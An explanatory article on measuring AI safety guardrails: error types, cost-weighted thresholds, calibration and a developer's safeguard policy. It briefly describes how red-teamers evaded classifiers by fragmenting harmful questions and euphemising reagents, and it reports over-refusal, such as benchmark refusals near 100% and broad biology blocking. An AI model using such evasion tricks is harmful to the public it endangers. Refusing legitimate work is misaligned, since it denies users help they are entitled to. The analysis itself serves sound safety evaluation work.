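# How safety evaluation differs from model-quality evaluation: unequal errors, severity, coverage of harmful cases and the cost to ordinary users

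## What a guardrail does and how it is scored

A guardrail is any mechanism that stops or alters a harmful exchange with an AI system. Most of these systems are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and increasingly operate other software at a user's request. Developers want a model to answer some requests and refuse other, similar ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents.

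Safety evaluation of a guardrail measures how well it separates such requests. Its arithmetic comes from model-quality evaluation, the older practice of measuring how often a model does its task correctly. Much of that arithmetic still applies, but a single average is no longer an adequate summary because of what a guardrail receives and what it decides.

### Separate classifiers

One common form of guardrail is a classifier, a program that runs alongside the model. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a function that takes content and returns either "allow" or "block". The content may be the user's prompt, the model's response, or the internal values the model computes while producing the response from the prompt. When the classifier returns "block", the system replaces the response with a stock refusal.

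A classifier can catch only the harm that is detectable in the text it receives. An input classifier receives only the prompt, and an output classifier receives only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers invited by Anthropic got past a system that used one of each. Some scattered a harmful question in fragments through a codebase in the prompt, so that no fragment looked suspicious. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless. The team then built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes, checks the response in batches alongside the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the new design and 13 in 695,000 against the old one. The new rate is roughly half the old one, but it is uncertain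 because it rests on only two findings.

A classifier also needs a policy to apply, which it often learns from training examples. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instead take a developer's written policy along with the content and return a classification. Applying a policy can require specialist knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a cut in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a request for ways to obscure high haircuts as an example of a harmful prompt that a general-purpose guardrail would probably let through.

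A guardrail usually allows or blocks a request based on a numerical score. Llama Guard, a widely used language-model classifier, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and *TWGuard* (2026) turns the probability of that word into a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on any request that scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the classifier would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

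A guardrail can act on a request without refusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage guardrail against cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that works on the model's internal activations and takes little compute. It screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a second, larger classifier. The results from both stages together determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, the flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is called fallback. An evaluator has to score the system's final decision. In one two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and counting all of that traffic as blocked would make the guardrail look far more obstructive than it was.

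### The model's own refusal

The other common form of guardrail needs no extra program, because developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. They typically collect human judgements of its responses and reward the kind that people prefer. The model can use the whole conversation and any system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer places before the user's first message. It produces no verdict separate from its response, which can refuse outright, steer the user somewhere safer, or refuse in the first sentence and help in the second.

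Anthropic grades the model's responses to harmful prompts and reports a harmless response rate, the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. For Fable 5.1, the rate was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, which uses Anthropic's system prompt. Some of the failures were debatable. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it deliberately grades such cases conservatively. It also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable prompts on sensitive subjects that the model declined. This was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. The system prompt therefore reduced harmful responses but slightly increased over-refusals, and readers need both rates to see this tradeoff.

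OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which is how often the model's response and actions comply with the company's safety policies. Both companies run these tests with their production classifiers switched off, so the figures describe only one layer of protection. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, has to defeat every layer. In one set of jailbreaks, 86% got past the model's trained refusal alone. Adding Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate to 4.4%, which means the classifiers caught about 95% of the attacks that the trained refusal had missed.

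The layers can also interfere with each other. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put several input filters in front of models that answer medical questions, and noted that a filter intercepts a query before the model can write a good refusal suited to the context, which leaves the user with a stock refusal.

### How evaluators measure model quality

Quality evaluation mostly runs on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a grader marks each of the model's outputs right or wrong. In NIST's *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology observes that evaluators often report a single figure, the proportion of correct outputs. With $n$ tasks, and a mark $s_i$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the figure is

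$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Even for ordinary tasks, an average score doesn't show how consistently models answer each question. A group of models that NIST examined averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about logical validity. The models tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but their answers to the same logic question varied more from one try to the next.

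The average score is a fair summary when every error counts the same, the test resembles real use, and nobody is searching for failures, but none of these assumptions holds for a guardrail.

The formula gives every task the same weight, $1/n$, but a guardrail's errors differ in severity. Blocking a homework question wastes some of a student's time, while letting through workable instructions for making a nerve agent may lead to deaths. A test set of harmful requests, especially hard ones, also differs greatly from a day's traffic, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its own tests "are not representative of average production traffic". Finally, an arithmetic problem stays the same after a model solves it, whereas people who want what a guardrail withholds keep changing their requests until one works.

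Some guidance for evaluators already treats safeguard testing and capability testing as separate work. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. It deals largely with capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs given tasks, and it excludes safeguard testing even where the grading could be automated.

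Guardrails also affect quality benchmarks, because models refuse some of the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of results for Claude Fable 5, one that included the fallback model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On biology and cybersecurity questions, the refusal rate was close to 100%. A refusal that lowers a model's score on a quality benchmark would raise it on a set of harmful prompts, so a refusal score means little unless we know which requests in the test should have been refused.

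### Four outcomes and five measures

Every request is either harmful or harmless, and the guardrail either stops it or lets it through. By convention, harmful requests are the "positive" class, like patients who have the disease in a medical test.

| | Guardrail stops it | Guardrail lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Harmless request** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

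Evaluators count the requests in each cell and calculate ratios from the counts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the standard formulas for accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Recall is the same as the block rate.

$$\text{block rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$$

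$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{block rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{block rate}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Guardrail metrics have different denominators. The block rate is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it stops. Precision is the share of stopped requests that are harmful, so it depends on how many harmful and harmless requests the guardrail receives. Accuracy is the share of all requests that the guardrail classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and block rate, and it leaves out true negatives, the harmless requests that the guardrail lets through.

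Papers use different names for these measures. *TRACE* (2026) reports a false-negative rate, which is one minus the block rate. Wang and colleagues call the share of attacks that a guardrail classifies as safe the "pass guardrail rate", and use "attack success rate" only for attacks that also draw a harmful response from the model the guardrail protects.

For example, the test set in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) held 369 policy violations and 238 benign requests. The guardrail missed 6 violations and blocked 1 benign request, so it had 363 true positives and 237 true negatives. Its block rate is 363/369, or 98.37%, and its false-positive rate is 1/238, or 0.42%. Precision is 99.73%, accuracy is 98.85% and F1 is 99.05%.

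All five figures are excellent, and the choice among them hardly matters. The choice matters more for a baseline in the same paper that had no training for the task. It missed 57 violations and blocked 85 of the 238 benign requests, more than a third, yet its F1 was 81.46%. A program that blocked every request would score 75.6% on that test set, because violations make up 61% of it and F1 gives no credit for allowing a benign request.

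F1 is also awkward for safety work because swapping precision and block rate leaves it unchanged. On one public test set, a guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) had a precision of 56.48% and a block rate of 87.85%, for an F1 of 68.76%. It caught most harmful prompts, but more than four in ten of its blocks were mistakes. If the two figures were reversed, only about 12% of its blocks would be mistakes and it would miss over 40% of harmful prompts, yet its F1 would be the same. The paper gives F1 in its main results and the two error rates in an appendix, which is common practice. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) argues for reporting precision and recall separately because false blocks and missed violations have different consequences. *TWGuard* adds the false-positive rate to the usual metrics because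 its developers had seen false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs in deployment.

A block rate by itself is also a poor guide. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* recommends a "policy compliance rate", which it likens to accuracy, and tests it on 215 interactions with a company chatbot. The share of violations detected rises from 75% with no added guardrail to 98.9% with three. The results also cover response time and throughput but include no false-positive rate, so a buyer cannot tell how many ordinary questions the three guardrails blocked. A low false-positive rate is not enough by itself either. In the medical tests, OpenAI's moderation classifier had a false-positive rate near zero but blocked only 46% of the harmful queries.

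### A running example

The following numbers are invented, and later sections return to them. A service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail stops 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The guardrail decides 99 + 989,901 = 990,000 requests correctly, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A guardrail that blocks nothing gets all 999,900 harmless requests right and all 100 harmful ones wrong, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.99%. The share of harmful requests blocked favors the working guardrail, 99% to 0%, but doesn't show that fewer than one in a hundred of its blocks hits a harmful request.

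Even a better classifier would not easily beat the empty guardrail on accuracy. The empty guardrail, which blocks nothing, makes 100 errors a day. A guardrail that misses one harmful request is more accurate only if it wrongly stops fewer than 99 of the 999,900 harmless ones, a false-positive rate below 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which is low for the field. If the invented service had that false-positive rate, it would turn away about 500 harmless requests a day and still be less accurate than the empty guardrail, because accuracy gives a blocked homework question the same weight as a delivered weapon recipe.

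## Unequal errors and the choice of threshold

An evaluator who weights wrongful blocks and missed harms separately may rank guardrails differently than one who uses accuracy, and also gets a rule for setting the threshold.

### The cost-minimising threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with one cost for each combination of decision and truth. The costs need not be money, and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. In the simplest version for a guardrail, correct decisions cost nothing:

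| | Request is harmful | Request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | 0 | $C_{FP}$ |
| **Allow** | $C_{FN}$ | 0 |

Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

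Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides gives $C_{FP} < p\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, and dividing gives the threshold $t^*$:

$$p > t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should block a request when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.5. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. The operator should then block even a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless, because the expected harm of blocking it equals 0.998 wrongful blocks and the expected harm of allowing it equals 1.998. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

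The threshold depends only on how many times worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one. An operator therefore has to decide how many wrongful blocks are worth accepting to stop one harmful request, but doesn't have to put a dollar figure on a nerve agent attack.

At a ratio of 999, the working guardrail's errors in the invented service add up to the equivalent of 9,999 + 999 = 10,998 wrongful blocks a day, and the empty one's add up to 100 × 999 = 99,900. The working guardrail stops 99 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so the two would tie at a ratio of 101. Anyone who considers a missed harm worse than 101 wrongful blocks should prefer the working guardrail, despite its lower accuracy.

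The costs can also differ from one request to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. The same reasoning supports a lower refusal threshold for requests about weapons than for requests for insults.

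Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A widely used dataset on German bank loans came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank makes no loan in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two costs should be equal. The costs included the missed profit from refusing a good customer, but not the gain from lending to one.

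### Scores and probabilities

The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated, meaning that about one in a thousand of the requests a guardrail scores at 0.001 are actually harmful. Guardrail scores are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that guardrails built from language models tend to be overconfident and that their calibration is poor under attack.

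Scores can also be calibrated for the test set but wrong for real traffic. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the requests were harmful, and it gives a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In the invented service, only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9,999. If harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as before, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate multiplies the two odds, giving 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.0009. That is just under the threshold of 0.001, so the operator should let the request through. On the classifier's own scale, the right threshold would be about 0.91, even though a missed harm is treated as 999 times as bad as a wrongful block.

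An operator does not need calibrated scores as long as the scores rank requests correctly. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank examples correctly, and recommends finding a threshold for them by experiment.

Many developers keep the default threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guardrails in Southeast Asian languages, says this is often suboptimal. F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for two widely used guardrails, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B.

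A lower threshold can score worse on accuracy and F1 and still be the better choice. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), lowering one small classifier's threshold from 0.37 to 0.15 raised its block rate for harmful prompts from 85% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 58.5% and F1 from 0.81 to 0.71. These figures imply that the test set was split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts and that the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 83%. Per 100 prompts of each kind, the lower threshold avoids 15 misses and adds 58 wrongful blocks. On that test set, it is the better choice for anyone who considers a miss more than about four times as bad as a wrongful block. With the invented service's traffic, a miss would have to be about 39,000 times as bad, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

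### Capping one error

Many operators would rather not name a cost ratio. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which statisticians first developed for testing hypotheses, requires a limit instead. The operator chooses the highest acceptable rate $\alpha$ for one kind of error and then minimises the other:

$$\text{minimise the false-negative rate, subject to false-positive rate} \le \alpha$$

Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this when they set their threshold to block 0.1% of WildChat conversations. An operator can also cap misses and minimise false positives. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, did this with historical data on state-led mass killings, which began in only 60 of 6,365 observations. A classifier trained to minimise total errors would concentrate on classifying the other 6,305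 correctly. They suggested that, with the best of three methods, a 20% cap on missed onsets was reasonable for someone willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

Setting a cap still implies a judgement about how much worse a missed harm is than a wrongful block. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the requests scoring exactly at the threshold set by the cap is harmful. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.02 is best for someone who considers a missed harm 49 times as bad as a wrongful block. An operator can calculate this ratio after choosing the cap, and should reconsider the cap if the ratio seems absurd.

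It is also easy to break a cap by accident. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, and for each one chose the lowest threshold that kept the capped error at or below 5% on the data in hand. Only about half of those thresholds met the limit for the population that the data came from. Their remedy is to set aside examples of the capped class, sort their scores, and choose a threshold far enough up the list that the chance of breaking the cap stays below some tolerance $\delta$. Even the highest of $n$ scores is too low a threshold with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the method requires

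$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A 5% cap with a 5% tolerance requires 59 examples. At the same tolerance, a 1% cap requires 299 and a 0.1% cap requires 2,995.

Keeping the false-positive rate under a cap can mean missing many more harmful cases. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score emails as phishing or legitimate, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. With a threshold tuned in the ordinary way, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of phishing emails. Setting the threshold from the scores of 2,000 separate legitimate emails lowered the false-positive rate to 0.8% and the share of phishing emails caught to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the same change cut the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but it also cut the share of phishing emails caught from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider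 too low to deploy.

Much of GPT-4o's loss came from coarse scores. The model used only 10 distinct values, so raising the threshold by one step left many more bad emails below it. Averaging the scores from three varied runs gave 105 distinct values and raised the share of bad emails caught to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. BERT, a smaller classifier the team had trained on such emails, produced 1,176 distinct values and lost almost nothing under the cap.

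The statistical guarantee in this method holds only while new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000 used to set the threshold. It also covers only false positives, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling these does not bound the rate at which unsafe cases get through. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proposes to control both error rates by leaving some cases undecided. A guardrail could send those cases to a second classifier or a fallback model, but the operator would then have to count the errors made there too.

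### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Evaluators can compare guardrails by capping the false-positive rate. To find recall at a 1% false-positive rate, they sort the harmless test items by score, set the threshold so that no more than 1% of them score above it, and calculate the share of harmful items that score above it. Each guardrail gets its own threshold, but all the guardrails block the same share of harmless items. Papers often write the result as TPR@FPR=0.01, where TPR is the true-positive rate, or block rate.

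A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the block rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and recall at 1% is the height of the curve where the false-positive rate is 1%. That point can be unstable on a small test set. With 400 harmless items, 1% is four items, so a handful of mislabelled ones could move the threshold a long way.

### What the usual metrics assume about costs

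Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that a metric should reflect the consequences of the decisions people make with a classifier. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers with binary classifiers used it.

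Accuracy ranks classifiers correctly only for someone who considers a false positive exactly as bad as a false negative. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, using accuracy would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

F1 also implies a ratio between the weight of a missed harm and the weight of a wrongful block. In the formula $F1 = 2\,TP/(2\,TP+FP+FN)$, the denominator is the number of blocked requests plus the number of harmful ones. Blocking one more request with probability $p$ of being harmful adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2p$ is greater than the current F1, so the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the guardrail can reach. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, and a missed harm counts 1.5 times as much as a wrongful block. As the guardrail improves,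 the ratio falls toward 1. F1 would imply a ratio of 999 only if the guardrail's best F1 were 0.002.

Some developers use a generalised version, $F_\beta$, in which a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*AlignTree* (2025) describes a jailbreak filter whose developers chose its thresholds this way. The formula can weight one kind of error more heavily than the other, but $\beta$ is hard to interpret as a measure of how much worse that error is. By the same argument as for F1, a guardrail with a best score of 0.8 would need a $\beta$ of about 28 to get a threshold of 0.001.

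The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. *TWGuard* uses a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But an average over all thresholds includes many that nobody would use. Flores and colleagues build on a result by David Hand. If scores are calibrated, AUC amounts to an average loss over different weightings of the two kinds of error, and the classifier's own scores determine how much each weighting counts. Two guardrails with different spreads of scores are therefore compared using different weightings of the errors.

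For independent decisions at a known threshold, Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit, a measure from medical statistics. For $n$ requests and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, so the formula converts wrongful blocks into an equivalent number of missed harms and subtracts that number from the harmful requests stopped. At a threshold of 0.001, the invented guardrail's 9,999 wrongful blocks count as about 10 missed harms. Its net benefit is 99 − 10 = 89 per million requests, the same as if it had stopped 89 harmful requests with no wrongful blocks. The empty guardrail's net benefit is 0, and blocking every request would give about −901.

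### When reasoning helps accuracy and hurts recall

An experiment at Apple shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety classifiers do better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They ran each model with and without reasoning, and both times used the probability of the word "Unsafe" in the verdict as the score. Four of the nine test sets contained user prompts, such as ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, and five contained model responses, such as HarmBench and BeaverTails.

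The main classifier was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the team had trained on safety examples. These are its averages across the nine test sets:

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |

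The classifier was more accurate with reasoning on, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items. With the threshold raised enough to cut this to 1%, it caught only about a third as many harmful items as the version without reasoning.

Chegini and colleagues trace the problem to overconfidence. With reasoning on, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for items the classifier got wrong. The team stopped the reasoning after each word or word fragment and recorded the score. In one example, the classifier's estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. On average, the scores of wrongly flagged items rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Those items end up with scores close to those of the truly harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful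 items. With reasoning off, scores were more moderate, and mistakes tended to have lower scores.

The loss of recall was more consistent than the gain in accuracy. The study tested eight other models without special safety training. With reasoning on, recall at 1% was lower for all eight, while accuracy rose for six and fell for two. All the models were open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current guardrails.

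Averaging the scores with reasoning on and off recovered much of the lost recall. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall at 1% false positives was 24.1% with reasoning on, 36.1% with it off and 33.0% with the average. Accuracy was 81.8%, 80.5% and 82.2%, respectively. Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 gave much worse results. QwQ-32B's recall without reasoning fell from 30.6% to 10.0%, and on several test sets it was zero. Chegini and colleagues suspect that stated confidence comes in steps too coarse for a precise threshold, much like the email scores in *ConformalGuard*.

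### When nobody knows the costs

An obvious objection to all this is that nobody knows how many wrongful blocks one missed harm is worth. Evaluators can respond by reporting results over a range of ratios. Suppose the invented service could replace its guardrail (A) with a more lenient one (B), which stops 90% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. The daily costs, measured in wrongful blocks, would be:

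| Cost of one missed harm | No guardrail | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,009 | 600 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 1,500 |
| 999 | 99,900 | 10,998 | 10,490 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,999 | 100,500 |

B has a lower weighted total of errors than A up to a ratio of about 1,055, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 50 or 500 can still agree on B.

Flores and colleagues turn such a range into a single score. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally, while their version covers only the thresholds that experts find plausible. They tested it on models that predict breast cancer, where doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Those thresholds imply that a missed cancer is between 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary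 treatment. Of the four models they compared, one tuned to the 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score but the best score within the plausible range.

For guardrails, the plausible range of thresholds may be much wider. If it runs from 0.00001 to 0.01, weighting all thresholds equally puts 90% of the weight above 0.001, so the score mostly reflects the views of people who worry least about missed harms. Flores and colleagues also offer a version based on log loss, another standard score for predicted probabilities, that gives roughly equal weight to each tenfold change in the cost ratio. This version would suit guardrails better, though choosing a weighting then also involves a judgment about costs.

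Someone who thinks the ratio in the invented service lies between 100 and 10,000 has to narrow that range before choosing between A and B, because the ranking changes within it. For the worst harms, the ratio may be so high that the calculation stops being useful. Above about 990,000, blocking every request would give a lower weighted error total than using A. At ratios like that, the result depends almost entirely on A's miss rate. If A missed two harmful requests a day instead of one, its total would nearly double, and few evaluators can measure a miss rate precisely enough to tell the two apart.

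The method also assumes that every missed harm in the test is equally serious. This is false for a test set that mixes insults with weapon recipes, unless the evaluator first grades them by severity. The two kinds of error also often affect different people. In prostate cancer screening, the same patient weighs the risk of dying against the side effects of treatment, and Flores and colleagues note that even then patients disagree. A guardrail's wrongful blocks affect its users, while the victims of a missed harm may never have used the service, so the operator who picks the ratio decides for both groups.

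## Different rules for different harms

A general-purpose model gets requests about everything from insults to nerve agents, so its operator has to decide, for each kind of harm, how to weigh answering a harmful request against refusing a harmless one. The result is an asymmetric policy, which deliberately accepts more of one kind of error to avoid the other. Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an unusually well-documented example because the company revised it several times in three months and usually explained why.

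### From a written policy to a threshold

The operator first decides which requests are in scope. In cybersecurity, according to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and responds to each group differently. Dual-use requests can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, someone who asks a model to find a security flaw may want to repair it or exploit it. With Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, Anthropic blocks prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests from the general public. Benign use includes secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to an attack.

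The operator then decides how far beyond that scope to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise narrowly miss. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the classifier may unlock only the low-risk material in the margin. A low blocking threshold creates such a margin automatically.

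Scope and margin also affect what counts as a false positive. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic uses the term only for requests that the classifier "is not intended to block". Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a virology question and gets an answer from a weaker model. The request was harmless, but virology is in scope, so by Anthropic's definition the classifier made no mistake. This false-positive rate measures how well the classifier follows the policy, but not the burden the policy places on legitimate users.

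### What happens after a flag

An operator can refuse a flagged request, fall back to a less capable model, send the request to a second classifier, or answer only the low-risk part. This choice determines how much a false positive affects a harmless user. A second check causes little more than a short delay, so the operator can use it on a lot of traffic. A refusal denies the user the whole answer. Fallback is somewhere in between, and Anthropic chose it for most of Fable 5's new safeguards, reasoning that users would much prefer an answer from its next-best model to no answer.

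Suppose a harmless user of the invented service loses a tenth as much from getting the weaker model's answer as from getting a refusal. When the guardrails refused flagged requests, the strict guardrail A was better than the lenient guardrail B only if a missed harm was more than about 1,055 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the guardrails send those requests to the weaker model instead, the threshold drops to about 106 times, and many more people would prefer the strict guardrail.

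That comparison assumes the weaker model is useless to an attacker. Suppose instead that a missed harm is as bad as 999 wrongful refusals, and that the weaker model's answer to a harmful request is as bad as 100. For a request that is harmful with probability $p$, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost, in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|
| Allow | $999p$ |
| Fall back | $0.1(1-p) + 100p$ |
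| Refuse | $1-p$ |

Allowing the request has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below about 0.0001, and refusing it does when $p$ is above about 0.009. Between those values, the operator should fall back. A single kind of harm can therefore need two thresholds, and a policy covering many kinds needs a set of them.

The same flag can also have different consequences in different products. Anthropic's website and apps automatically switched flagged Fable 5 requests to a fallback model and told the user which model had answered. The Messages API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, although developers could turn on fallback. With the same classifier and threshold, a false positive gave a website user a somewhat worse answer but could leave an API user with no answer.

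How much a fallback matters also depends on the user. Someone who wants help reading a blood test may not notice the difference between two good models, but a drug designer who chose Fable 5 for its skill in biology loses access to that skill.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its underlying model is the same as that of Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 came with new classifiers for four kinds of request:

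| Kind of request | Scope at launch | Action after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploiting software flaws and other offensive tasks | Visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on these subjects | Visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Distillation | Attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competing model | Visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 |
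| Frontier AI development | Work such as building the infrastructure to train large models | A weakened answer from Fable 5, with no notice |

The biology rule was exceptionally broad. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. These predictions are useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

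Anthropic also tested whether the model could replace scarce expertise. It paired each of six biologists with a language-model expert and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that each plan would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is worrying because a shortage of experts is one of the main obstacles to developing new biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for replacing such experts, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

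Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". A session can contain many requests, and it counts if any one of them is flagged. If each request in a 20-request session had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions would include a flag. The figure also combines correct flags with mistaken ones and averages over all users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and triggered the safeguards in every one, they would add only two percentage points to the total.

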